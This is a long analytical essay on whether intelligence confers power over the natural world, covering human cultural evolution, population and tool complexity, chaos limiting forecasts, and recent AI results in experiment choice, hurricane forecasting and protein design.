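Animals feed almost entirely on other living things, most of which have evolved defences such as speed, shells or poison. The psychologist Steven Pinker (2010), in *The cognitive niche*, argues that humans got past these defences by reasoning about cause and effect. A person can invent a trap, or a way to soak the poison out of a root, within one lifetime, while the animal or plant needs many generations to evolve a response.

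One of Pinker's examples is an armadillo hunt by the Yanomamö of the Amazon. The hunters smoked out a burrow, sealed the exits where smoke appeared, and dug several holes without finding the animal. Then one man knotted the end of a vine, fed it down the tunnel and twirled it so the others could hear through the ground where the burrow ran. They dug there and found the armadillo. The vine may have been one man's idea, but the hunters had inherited much of the method and needed several people to carry it out. Pinker accepts this, and thinks that know-how, cooperation and language evolved together, each making the others more valuable.

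In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) explain human success mainly by the knowledge each generation learns from earlier ones. They agree that people are probably smarter than chimpanzees, but they think nobody is smart enough to work out alone how to live in even one habitat.

The psychologist Michael Tomasello emphasises the ability to share a goal and a plan with someone else, which he calls shared intentionality. *Life history impacts on infancy and the evolution of human social cognition* (2023) reports that researchers repeatedly identify widespread cooperation as the benefit of this ability. Cooperation can't be the whole explanation for human dominance, because ants cooperate in colonies of millions but don't dominate other species as humans do. Human cooperation is unusual because the partners are often unrelated and can agree to do something new.

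### Tests on apes and small children

In the most direct comparison, described in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half, who could talk but had not started school. The physical tasks included tracking a hidden reward, comparing quantities and choosing a tool that would work. The social tasks included following someone's gaze and copying a solution. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have led by about as much on the physical tasks as on the social ones.

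| Share of trials correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical tasks** | **68%** | **68%** | **59%** |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Cause and effect | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| **Social tasks** | **74%** | **36%** | **33%** |
| Learning by watching | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Working out what others see or want | 65% | 40% | 36% |

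The children and chimpanzees tied on the physical tasks, though chimpanzees were far better at using a stick to pull in a reward (74% against 23%). On the social tasks, the children scored twice as high. About two-thirds of that gap comes from learning by watching, which was tested in only three trials.

These results favour the cultural explanation, though less decisively than the table suggests. Subjects could succeed by guessing on 90% of the physical tasks but only a third of the social ones, which may have hidden some differences in physical reasoning. Herrmann and colleagues also point out that the children did better on three tasks that required judging a cause before touching anything. Humans may therefore have a general talent for inferring hidden causes, including other people's thoughts, which would be closer to Pinker's view.

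Age also complicates the comparison, because the chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children's brains still had years of growth ahead. Human adults are far better than chimpanzees at physical reasoning, but nobody can say how much of this advantage comes from a larger brain and how much from schooling and language, since no human adult has grown up without a culture.

### What people could not work out for themselves

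In 1845, Sir John Franklin left Britain with two well-equipped ships to find the Northwest Passage. Ice trapped them off King William Island in the Canadian Arctic, where the Netsilik Inuit had lived for almost a thousand years, and every member of the expedition died. Roald Amundsen wintered on the same island in 1903 and 1904, learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and completed the passage. Boyd and colleagues conclude that ordinary human intelligence could not make up for the knowledge Franklin's men lacked, even over two years. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Franklin had more than a hundred men to feed on an island that supported small bands of hunters.

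The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland are a better test. In the 1820s, an epidemic killed many of their older and more knowledgeable members. For about 40 years, the survivors had no kayaks, bows or fish spears, although these would have been useful. Around 1862, migrants from Baffin Island brought the tools back, and the Polar Inuit adopted them at once. Throughout, they had the same brains, land and materials, and they remembered the tools they had lost.

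However, copying others does not automatically help a population. Suppose that a good hunting method yields 10 units of food and that working it out alone uses up 4, so independent learners end up with 6. The first person to copy keeps all 10, so copying spreads. As it spreads, more people copy from other copiers, and when the herds move or the climate shifts, they increasingly learn outdated methods. Copying stops spreading when copiers also average 6, which leaves the group no better off than if nobody had copied.

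Boyd and colleagues show that copying benefits a group only if it also increases the supply of new knowledge. This can happen when people copy only what is hard to learn alone, when they copy whoever is most successful, or when each generation improves slightly on what it inherited. In 1824, a Greenlandic hunter named Jens Reimer fixed a wooden rudder to his kayak to keep it steady while he aimed a gun, but the rudder worked poorly. Younger hunters made crude copies and, out of embarrassment, hid them below the waterline, where they worked better than the original. Over the next fifty years, hunters refined the device into a keel.

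### Population size and toolkits

If knowledge accumulates this way, a larger group should have more of it. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, put this into a model in which every learner copies the most skilled person. Most fall short, typically by an amount α, but learners also vary by an amount β, and a few surpass their teacher through luck or experiment. With N learners, average skill changes each generation by

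Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

If β is 1, the skill survives in any group with more than about 83 learners when α is 5, but the group needs about 12,400 when α is 10. A shrinking population should therefore lose its hard skills while keeping its easy ones.

Henrich applies this to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool, while people across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets and fishing spears. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools in layers from 7,000 years ago, one for every fifteen in layers from 4,000 years ago, and no bone tools in layers from the last 3,500 years.

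Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, object that bone points are the only tool the Tasmanians are known to have given up. Bone points are easy to make by breaking a bone and grinding the end, and the Tasmanians went on making woven baskets and seaworthy canoes. Henrich himself accepts that they may never have had some of the missing tools. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2016) replied in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that little in the theory depended on Tasmania, and deferred discussion of it to a separate paper. The critics are more convincing on this point, because under the model hard skills should disappear first.

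Fishing tools in the Pacific fit the model better. Kline and Boyd (2010), in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, compared ten island groups around the time of early European contact. Malekula had about 1,100 people and 13 kinds of tool, while Hawaii had 275,000 people and 71. Tools on islands with more people also tended to have more working parts. But the sample is small and includes exceptions. The Trobriand Islands had 8,000 people and 19 kinds of tool, while Yap had fewer than 5,000 people and 43.

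Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that compared population with at least one other possible cause, and only two supported the population theory. One was Kline and Boyd's. The other was *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (2013), led by Collard, one of the critics. It found that population accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of tools across 40 societies. *Expanding the causal menu* (2024) reports that the risk of food running out predicts complex tools among hunter-gatherers better than population density does.

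Henrich and colleagues reply that census figures are the wrong measure, because neighbouring groups that exchange ideas act as one large population. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test unless someone also measures contact between groups. Laboratory results conflict too. Henrich and colleagues cite experiments in which larger groups built up more skill. But in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019), where people folded paper planes after seeing earlier participants' work, the planes improved over the generations only when each person saw a single predecessor's plane. Seeing two or four may have overloaded their memory. Larger numbers seem to help in some conditions, but nobody has established which. The Polar Inuit case doesn't depend on the answer, since it concerns whether people need inherited knowledge at all.

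### The long wait for farming

As Klotz points out in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026), *Homo sapiens* took about 290,000 years to develop farming and then only another 10,000 to develop nuclear weapons. Farming began independently in the Middle East, China, New Guinea and the Americas, all within several thousand years of the end of the last ice age. People in these regions had lived apart for tens of thousands of years, so they probably did not all become cleverer at the same time. A warmer and steadier climate, growing populations and accumulated knowledge are more plausible causes. Almost all of the growth in human power over the land came after farming began, although people's brains were still much like those of their ancestors before farming.

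Intelligence was therefore not sufficient for power over the Earth, and differences in intelligence can't explain why people in 2000 could do so much more than people in 20,000 BC. But it could still have limited how fast humans gained that power. A much more intelligent species might have started farming after 3,000 years instead of 290,000, or it might also have had to wait for the ice age to end. We know of no such species, so we can't tell which.

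### Room above the human level

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* suggests that humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". He reasons that if intelligence rises slowly over evolutionary time, and civilization starts soon after some species has enough of it, then the first species to start one will be only just capable of doing so. Humans would then be close to the minimum intelligence required, with no reason to think they are close to the maximum possible.

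The wait for farming complicates this a little, because people evidently had enough ability long before they used it. But 290,000 years is only about 5% of the time since humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor, so "soon" is still fair. The drawbacks of large brains also help Bostrom's case. Pinker lists the energy they use, the difficulty of giving birth to a large-headed baby and the risk of injury. These drawbacks could have stopped human brains from growing further even if more intelligence would have been useful.

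So intelligence above the human level is probably possible, but the argument does not show how useful it would be. The first aeroplanes could barely fly, and later ones flew more than forty times as fast. The first sewing needles were presumably also the worst, but a modern needle sews only somewhat better than a good bone one.

### Intelligence and survival

Klotz doubts that general intelligence should count as a success. Without it, horseshoe crabs have existed for more than 450 million years, roughly 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, and crocodilians for about 250 million. When an asteroid caused a mass extinction 66 million years ago, the animals that survived tended to be small and able to eat many things and shelter underground or in water. Klotz also cites research that found a higher extinction risk in mammals with larger brains, which have longer pregnancies and smaller litters.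 Humans have also invented several ways to cause their own extinction, most of them in the last century. Klotz thinks even an AI system with good goals would carry this danger, because a general ability to change the world exceeds the ability to predict the results.

The comparison of lifespans is weak because horseshoe crabs and crocodilians are whole groups of species, most of them extinct, whereas *Homo sapiens* is one species. It is also biased, as Klotz concedes, because the lineages we can still observe are the ones that happened to last. The claim that only intelligent species endanger themselves is also doubtful. Cyanobacteria, which Klotz offers as a model of durability, filled the air with oxygen more than two billion years ago, and some geologists think this set off an ice age that nearly ended life at the surface.

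The objection Klotz finds most compelling is that an intelligent species might prevent its own extinction, but no species has yet shown it can. In 2022, NASA changed the orbit of a small asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it, though the asteroid posed no threat.

Klotz's argument is consistent with the view that intelligence brings power, since it depends on humans being powerful enough to destroy themselves. But it gives a reason to expect different kinds of power to grow at different rates. If the ability to change the world grows faster than the ability to foresee the results, more intelligence could cause a great deal of damage before it enabled anyone to reshape the Earth as they chose.

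### What the chimpanzee gap predicts for AI

Human brains are about three times as large as chimpanzees', and the two lineages split about six million years ago. Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano have argued for years about what this implies for machines.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky treats human evolution as evidence about the returns to investing in cognition. A few million years of ordinary natural selection, a larger brain and some changes in its organisation were enough to turn apes with sticks into a species that landed on the Moon. The returns did not shrink sharply. An AI project might therefore reach a point where a modest increase in computing power, or a few better algorithms, produces an enormous increase in ability. There might be little warning, because systems just below that point would seem about as threatening as chimpanzees.

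Christiano replied in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018) that chimpanzees are bad at technology because natural selection only ever favoured other skills in them, such as finding fruit, winning allies and raising young, at which the human advantage is much smaller. Selection had therefore left an easy improvement unmade for millions of years. AI developers, by contrast, try to make every system useful and would quickly notice an easy improvement. Christiano therefore expected AI to transform the economy gradually, with world output doubling within some four-year period before it ever doubled within one year.

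The ape experiments give Christiano some support. Chimpanzees matched the children at physical tasks but fell far behind them at learning by watching. If the gap between the species came mainly from humans becoming able to accumulate knowledge, that change happens only once. AI systems start with its results because they learn from human writing, so there is no particular reason to expect a second jump of the same size just above the human level. AI has also become useful gradually so far, as Christiano predicted.

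Yudkowsky's position still holds if there are other thresholds. A system that could redesign its own mind, for example, would have an ability no human has ever had. The gap between chimpanzees and humans shows that a threshold of this general kind has existed once, but it doesn't show whether there is another or where it would be.

### AI systems could have the other two advantages

Even if humans dominate other species mostly because of inherited knowledge and cooperation, AI would not necessarily remain weak, because AI systems may have both. Developers train them on much of what people have written down. As Bostrom pointed out, a copy starts with everything the original knew. Thousands of copies can work at once and send each other their results. In Henrich's formula, α (the loss in copying a skill) would be close to zero, N (the number of learners) would be enormous, and a generation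 of learners might last only days.

As Henrich notes, perfect copying makes β zero as well as α, so skill never declines but also never improves, however many learners there are, because improvement comes from the variation between them. Developers can restore some variation by giving copies different tasks or by training different AI models. But in Henrich's model, going from a thousand learners to a million not quite doubles the gain from variation, since the gain depends on the logarithm of N. Identical copies may also share blind spots.

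Written knowledge also has gaps, so a system trained on text and images may be unable to practise a craft that nobody has recorded in enough detail, just as the Polar Inuit remembered kayaks but could not build them. Bodies matter too. Pinker notes that grasping hands and upright walking came before the growth of the human brain, so our ancestors could turn each gain in imagination into a tool. An AI system does not start with hands, so it has to obtain them from someone or build them.

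Identical copies of a model do not automatically cooperate, since two copies working for rival companies have different instructions. A group that does cooperate still needs a way to tell good ideas from bad ones. Greenland's hunters found out which kayak keel worked by firing guns from their kayaks. A million copies of a model that could not test the keels would have to choose between designs using only reasoning and old records.

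## How far better reasoning can replace data and experiment

To reshape land as intended, a planner has to know in advance what an intervention will do, or find out soon enough to correct it. Greenland's kayak builders learned by trial and error. A superintelligence would save a great deal of time if it could instead deduce the answers from existing records and known physical laws. How often it could do so depends on the subject. Weather is one of the hardest, even though meteorologists know the physics well.

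### Chaos and the limits of forecasting

A system is chaotic when small differences in its starting state grow exponentially. Suppose that the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days, which is roughly right for large weather systems. The forecast then stays useful for

days = 2 × log₂ (largest tolerable error ÷ error at the start)

Errors in a weather forecast double about every two days, so measuring today's weather a thousand times more precisely, which offsets about ten doublings (2¹⁰ is 1,024), extends the forecast by about 20 days. A millionfold improvement extends it by about 40. To see a year further ahead, forecasters would have to improve their measurements by a factor of about 10⁵⁵, which is larger than the number of atoms in the Earth, about 10⁵⁰.

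Even these figures are optimistic. Small swirls of air develop within minutes and storms over days, so errors in measuring the swirls double faster, and removing them extends the forecast only a little. Edward Lorenz, the meteorologist who pioneered the study of chaos, estimated in 1969 that this limits forecasts to two or three weeks, however good the instruments.

*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) gives a smaller case. Each time the ball hits one of the round bumpers, uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold. After 12 bounces, an uncertainty the size of an atom has grown as large as the bumper, since 5¹² is about 244 million. Quantum mechanics guarantees some uncertainty at the atomic scale, so no amount of intelligence would let a player predict the ball's path much beyond 12 bounces.

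Heninger and Johnson wrote *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023) for AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. They conclude that even a superintelligence with unlimited memory and computing power would have to start from approximate measurements, which in a chaotic system contain almost no information about the distant future. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) compares three games. Most people can already play tic-tac-toe perfectly, chess programs are far better than any human, and nobody can plan many bounces ahead in pinball.

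Averages in chaotic systems are often predictable. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on a given day in 2050, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. Predicting averages may be enough for a land manager, who might want trees on a tenth of a savanna but not care where each one stands. Heninger and Johnson describe two exceptions. The averages may drift unpredictably, or the system may be able to settle into any of several patterns. For example, at the same nutrient level, a shallow lake can be clear and full of plants or murky with algae.

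AI Impacts thinks that complicated food webs are probably chaotic too, but notes that chaos is hard to distinguish from the effects of a changing environment. In *Chaos in a long-term experiment with a plankton community*, Benincà, Huisman and colleagues (2008) avoided this problem by keeping a food web from the Baltic Sea under constant conditions in a laboratory tank. They sampled it twice a week for more than 2,300 days. The numbers of each species still rose and fell enormously, and the team could predict them only 15 to 30 days ahead.

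None of this shows how close humans already are to the limits of prediction. Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, accepts that such limits exist but thinks AI could still improve substantially on human ability. A forum post, *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, adds that if chaos made effective planning impossible, it would have stopped humans too. Chaos would protect people from a superintelligence only if they had already found nearly all the predictable patterns in the world, and nobody has shown that they have. Humans may be fairly close to the limit in weather, since Heninger and Johnson put the useful range of forecasts at about ten days, but nobody knows where the limit is for forests and oceans.

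### Steering without long-range forecasts

A good pinball player doesn't need to know where the ball will be after 12 bounces. One reader of Heninger's essay *You can't predict a game of pinball* objected in a forum discussion that the limits of a player's skill can't be inferred from the path of a ball in a machine with no player. AI Impacts accepts that a machine could beat people at pinball by reacting faster or by keeping the ball out of the most chaotic parts of the board. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* made a similar point about weather, which people deal with largely by preparing for whatever comes.

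Repeated correction can keep even a chaotic system near a target. In the weather example, suppose someone could measure the error and cancel all but a small remainder that the instruments miss. This remainder grows by a factor of 1.4 between corrections if they are made daily, and by a factor of about 1,000 if they are made every 20 days. Someone who corrects daily needs to forecast only one day ahead, even if the work continues for years.

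According to AI Impacts, controlling a chaotic system requires corrections that come faster than the errors grow and that act on the same things the chaos amplifies. Occasionally a controller can do without measurements. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* gives the example of a double pendulum, which swings chaotically when left alone but stands upright if its support vibrates fast enough. The weekly releases of sterile screwworm flies in Panama were also a kind of control, since nobody had to forecast where each wild fly would go.

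One reader in the LessWrong discussion says chaotic systems can be steered because they amplify small pushes as well as small errors. A push of one unit grows to a thousand units in 20 days. But an unmeasured gust of wind grows just as quickly, so the controller must track every disturbance as large as the push. Another reader replies that the controller must also keep intervening, since a chaotic system soon departs from the plan once the controller stops.

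It is hard to steer a system that responds slowly. Suppose a shower is 10 degrees too cold and water takes three minutes to travel from the tap. A bather who raises the temperature by 10 degrees every minute will have added 30 degrees before feeling any change, and the water will then be 20 degrees too hot. A cleverer bather makes one change and waits. A forest may take thirty years to respond, which allows about three corrections in a century. Steering it with so few corrections requires a good model of how it will respond.

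Steering also fails when nobody can undo a mistake. Changing the plan will not bring back an extinct species, and an introduced animal may spread too far to be removed. The planner then has to be right the first time, which requires the long-range prediction that steering was supposed to make unnecessary. A careful planner could avoid irreversible steps or try them on an island first, but this rules out some configurations and delays others.

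### Amodei's five limits

Amodei includes chaos in a list of five factors that limit what intelligence can achieve or that have to accompany it. The right-hand column shows how they apply to land.

| Limiting factor | Amodei's example | For someone reshaping land |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Experiments on cells and animals take a certain amount of time | An oak takes decades to mature |
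| Need for data | Physicists have many theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them | Few people have sampled the life deep underground |
| Intrinsic complexity | Three bodies moving under one another's gravity | Food webs with hundreds of species |
| Constraints from humans | Laws on clinical trials, and people's habits | Landowners and voters may refuse |
| Physical laws | Nobody can travel faster than light or unstir a pudding | Sunlight limits how fast plants grow |

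Amodei also points out that scientists often have to run experiments in sequence, each building on the last, so a project may have a minimum duration that no amount of intelligence can shorten.

Suppose a team has 1,000 candidate mixtures of plants for a dry hillside, and testing one takes a season. Testing them all would take 1,000 seasons with one plot, but only one season with 1,000 plots. If better reasoning rules out all but eight mixtures, the team can finish in one season with eight plots, so reasoning has replaced 992 plots. But if the work has ten stages that each take a season and depend on the result of the one before, it takes at least ten seasons, however many plots the team has. Better reasoning shortens this work only if the team can predict a stage's result well enough to skip that stage. Some experiments, such as those on the whole Atlantic Ocean, can't be run in parallel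 because there is only one copy of the thing being tested.

Amodei is nevertheless optimistic about biology. He thinks more than half of the field's progress comes from roughly one major discovery a year, usually a tool for measuring or altering living things. He also thinks many more talented researchers could make such discoveries ten times as fast. His evidence is that a small number of people make them, often the same people repeatedly, and that they tend to come long after they became possible. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

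This is good evidence that the lack of an idea delayed some discoveries. It is weaker evidence about the rest of biology, because a discovery that needed a thirty-year experiment wouldn't look overdue, so it wouldn't be on such a list. Amodei's argument is strongest for new instruments, since they help produce the missing data. He expects AI to act as a biologist who designs experiments and directs robots or people to carry them out, which is a larger role than analysing existing data.

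### Simulation and practice

The journalist Timothy B. Lee doubts that a planner who can't experiment on the real world can get around the shortage of data by experimenting on a simulated one. In *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, published in Understanding AI, he argues that accurate simulation takes a lot of real-world data, and he calls gathering data "an essential precondition for creating a realistic simulation".

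In an earlier Understanding AI essay, *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, Lee contrasts most of the world's problems with chess. The rules of chess are complete and exact, so a program can work out what each move leads to by calculation alone. Inventors have no such rules and need to experiment. Thomas Edison, for example, tried 1,600 materials in his search for a good light-bulb filament. Lee also imagines a student who reaches the frontier of physics after reading 20 textbooks. Reading 180 more would hardly help her, since they mostly repeat what she knows.

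Chess has far too many possible games for a computer to search them all, as a reader pointed out below the essay. The program AlphaZero played against itself for nine hours and developed the kind of judgement that Lee says comes from experience. It could practise so quickly because it had a perfect simulation of chess, but engineers have no perfect simulation of soil.

Bostrom told Lee in an interview that a smarter designer can search more possible designs and choose one that will work even if some measurements are off, much as Lego bricks click into place without anyone measuring them. An ecologist could similarly choose plants that tolerate a wide range of rainfall. This method is less useful when someone wants an exact result, because a robust design may produce a different landscape from the one they wanted.

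Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, applies a related argument to the AI systems that now do much of the research on their successors. He thinks they won't quickly become superintelligent at everything, for these reasons:

1. Nobody gets good at most tasks without practice.
2. For most tasks, AI companies have descriptions and advice, but no record of people actually doing the task step by step.
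3. Learning more from each example doesn't help when there are no examples.
4. Simulations don't fill the gap, because a system that has never done the real task can't tell whether the simulated version is accurate.

Reed's main exception is programming, because the text of a program is the work itself. He contrasts this with the board game Dominion, where Claude writes convincing strategy advice but plays less well. He also argues that some data doesn't exist until people act. For example, nobody can look up how customers will respond to a product that no company has offered, and often the customers don't know either.

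Reed admits that his second step is partly a guess. His point about customers also doesn't apply to soil or plankton, which have no preferences to reveal and follow known physical laws. The argument about practice applies more widely. Sotala cites a 1992 study by the psychologist James Shanteau, who compared professions in which experts perform well, such as weather forecasters, test pilots and grain inspectors, with ones in which they perform badly, such as parole officers, clinical psychologists and stock brokers. The good performers tended to repeat the same task and soon learn whether they had been right. A forest manager may see the results of only one or two decisions in a whole career.

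Lack of practice is less of an obstacle to someone who only wants to do damage, since far more outcomes count as success.

### How much existing knowledge still holds

People who expect more from superintelligence reply that physicists already know the laws governing everything that happens in a forest or a cell. In principle, then, an experiment that involves only known physics replaces a long calculation, and a better reasoner should need far fewer such experiments.

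But the laws don't describe the starting point, so nobody could deduce from them that dogs exist or which fungi live in a particular field. The calculations are also often too large for any computer. A single pair of sodium and chlorine atoms, the smallest unit of table salt, has 28 electrons. Storing their joint quantum state on a coarse grid, with ten points in each of three directions for every electron, would take 10⁸⁴ numbers, while the observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Chemists use approximations instead and check them against experiments.

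A superintelligence could find better approximations or learn patterns directly from data without calculating the physics. DeepMind's AlphaFold did the latter for the shapes of proteins. It learned from roughly 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured over about half a century, and it can now predict many shapes that would once have taken months to measure in a laboratory. AlphaFold gives some support both to the view that existing data holds far more than people have extracted and to the view that the measurements had to come first.

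Both are right about proteins. But records of rivers, soils and animal populations are much patchier than protein data, so AlphaFold's success doesn't show how much is left to find in them. We can learn more from recent cases in which AI systems did better than people who had the same information.

### Mathematics without experiments

Mathematicians need no data from the outside world. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (November 2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP in November 2026. The problem had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc.

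For a table with 20 rows, the formulas for the determinant and the permanent each have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products. A well-known shortcut gives the determinant in a few thousand steps. The new proofs establish that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications it takes grows faster than any fixed power of the number of rows. Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every logical step.

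For more than forty years, human mathematicians had all the information they needed to solve the problem but lacked the right reasoning. So in mathematics, at least, people had come nowhere near exhausting the available information. The result doesn't show how many experiments intelligence can save, because this problem required none. An AI system can also check a proof within a computer and try again, but it can't test changes to a river that way.

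### Choosing better experiments

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well AI systems choose experiments. They wrote eight problems from AI research, such as selecting training data for a language model. In each run, one AI model or human expert decided which experiments to do and what to conclude from them, while a separate AI system wrote the code. Every model and expert had the same budget of 40 hours on one graphics processor. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best human attempt at each problem, drawing on 24 experts in total.

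The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as these human attempts. At that rate, it needs about 17 hours to get as far as the expert gets in 40. The estimate is uncertain because it is based on only eight problems (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost $282 with the model and $9,123 with an expert. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, though the quality of their final results has doubled only about every 15 months.

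This is direct evidence that better judgement can replace some experimentation. Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether an older model, Claude Opus 5.0, did better when they made it think longer between experiments. It was 1.38 times as efficient, at a 53% higher total cost. The confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may have made no difference.

In another test, models predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments without running them. The baseline was to guess that each score would equal the previous one. Recent models have about half as much error as this baseline, excluding random variation that nobody could predict. If the trend continues, they will have 90% less error than the baseline by about October 2030. A researcher who can predict a result that accurately may not need to run the experiment.

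Jaffe and Sherburn found that the models gained their advantage without introducing any component new to the literature in 540 of their submissions. The human experts' submissions had no new components either. The models were worse than the best experts at judging whether an improvement was real. Those experts began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, while one leading model, Claude Fable 5.1, rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

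The problems were easy in one important respect, because a program could typically score an attempt in under ten minutes. On four of them, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method, and Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. That comparison is unfair to the model because the experts had seen their scores, and four problems are too few to rule out chance. But land managers also rarely have a reliable score to work from.

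Jaffe and Sherburn measured only how well models work on a problem someone else has chosen. TASTE tests how well models judge which safety research proposals are better. Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026) found that the best model matched experts' choices on this test 60% of the time. Anthropic estimates that human researchers do so 77% of the time.

Nobody has tested whether the factor of 2.3 applies to ecology. If it did, a series of field trials that takes 40 growing seasons would still take about 17 seasons, or 17 years.

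### Forecasting hurricanes

Hurricane forecasters can't run experiments on hurricanes, but they have long records. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes an AI model trained on nearly 20 terabytes of global atmospheric data and records of nearly 5,000 storms. On average, the model's three-day forecasts of a storm's path, strength and wind extent are as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Google DeepMind estimates that this improvement equals about a decade of normal progress.

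WeatherNext achieves this by dividing the atmosphere into squares 28 kilometres across, a grid that Google DeepMind describes as 100 times coarser than those of traditional models. Meteorologists had thought that predicting a storm's strength required very fine detail around its core, and scientists don't fully understand why the model does so well. So the existing records held useful patterns that experts had missed, as the optimists about existing data would expect.

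The improvement also extends to new storms. Fortune (2025) reported that the model did best at 72 hours or less in its first live test, on Hurricane Erin, although forecasters care most about three to five days, when officials order evacuations. A year later, the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry found in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026) that by early September the model had predicted that season's storm paths better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by up to 30% at five days.

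An extra day of forecasting helps people in a storm's path a great deal, but it is of little use to anyone who wants to plan a region's weather. If errors double every two days, gaining a day means reducing them by about 30%. Chaos also makes each further day at least as hard to gain as the last. To handle the remaining uncertainty, Google DeepMind produces 1,000 possible versions of each storm, which forecasters can use to estimate the odds of rare events such as sudden strengthening.

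In this case, the model made better use of observations that people had already collected, at great expense, with satellites, aircraft and weather stations. It did not replace any experiments, and it still needs new measurements of the atmosphere for every forecast.

### Designing proteins

Protein designers have to test their work in a laboratory. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes how the company's general-purpose models designed proteins to bind to five chosen targets. Specialised biology models helped supply the sequences and select candidates. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding for all five targets. About one design in nine bound to its target, according to *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (UA.News, November 2026).

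At that rate, and if the designs succeed or fail independently, a laboratory that tests 26 of them has about a 95% chance of finding at least one that binds:

1 − 0.89²⁶ ≈ 0.95

Without any design, the search would take far longer. Keefe and Szostak (2001), in *Functional proteins from a random-sequence library*, made trillions of random proteins and estimated that about one in 10¹¹ could bind ATP, a small molecule that cells use for energy. OpenAI's targets were different, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is so large that design must have replaced nearly all of the blind search. Not all of this improvement is due to GPT-6, since specialised programs had already reached similar success rates, and all of them depend on decades of measurements.

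The remaining tests were still necessary because nobody knew in advance which ninth of the designs would work. Binding is also only an early step. A drug developer would next have to find out what the protein does in cells, then in animals, then in people, and each stage takes longer than the last.

### From proteins to ecosystems

The rate at which AI systems save laboratory experiments is weak evidence of how well they could control an ecosystem. It takes a laboratory days or weeks to learn whether a protein binds, and a forecaster learns within five days whether a hurricane followed the predicted path. Developers can use thousands of such results to improve an AI system. Someone who changes the mixture of trees in a forest may wait decades for one result, and the next forest will have different soil, insects and rainfall.

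Being able to predict something also doesn't mean knowing how to change it. A falling barometer is a good sign that a storm is coming, but pushing the needle back up won't stop the storm. WeatherNext was trained on storms that nobody had tried to alter, so its accuracy doesn't show that it could predict the effect of cooling the sea in front of one. Records of undisturbed forests have the same limitation. To learn what an intervention does, people usually have to try it or find a place where something similar happened by accident.

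Laboratory researchers can easily discard failed attempts, such as eight proteins out of nine that don't bind. A manager who introduced nine species to a lake and found that only one worked as intended would still have to deal with the other eight, which would affect one another as well as the lake. With hundreds of species already present, the possible pairs alone number in the tens of thousands. The builders of Biosphere 2 encountered unforeseen interactions of this kind.

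A fairer test could begin with tanks of plankton. Researchers would first choose a target mixture of species, then let an AI system and a team of ecologists each manage a hundred tanks, and measure how close each came to the target and for how long. Plankton reproduce within days, so the managers could learn from many rounds of correction in a year. Success would show that an AI system can steer a small chaotic food web when feedback is quick and mistakes do little harm. A forest would be a harder test because many of its trees would outlive the researchers.

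## How fast automated industry could reproduce itself

A planner who knew exactly how a forest would respond to planting would still need machines and someone to run them. In 2024, Mexico and its neighbours knew how to stop the screwworm but had too few factories producing sterile flies. Rich countries add to their machinery slowly, and in the United States capital input doubles about every 21 years. If AI could shorten that to a year or two, many projects that now lack equipment would soon have it.

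### Why labour limits production today

A workshop with ten lathes and ten machinists gains almost nothing from an eleventh lathe. The owner can buy better lathes, and such improvements have made workers far more productive over the last two centuries. But nobody can manufacture a machinist, and raising and training one takes about twenty years.

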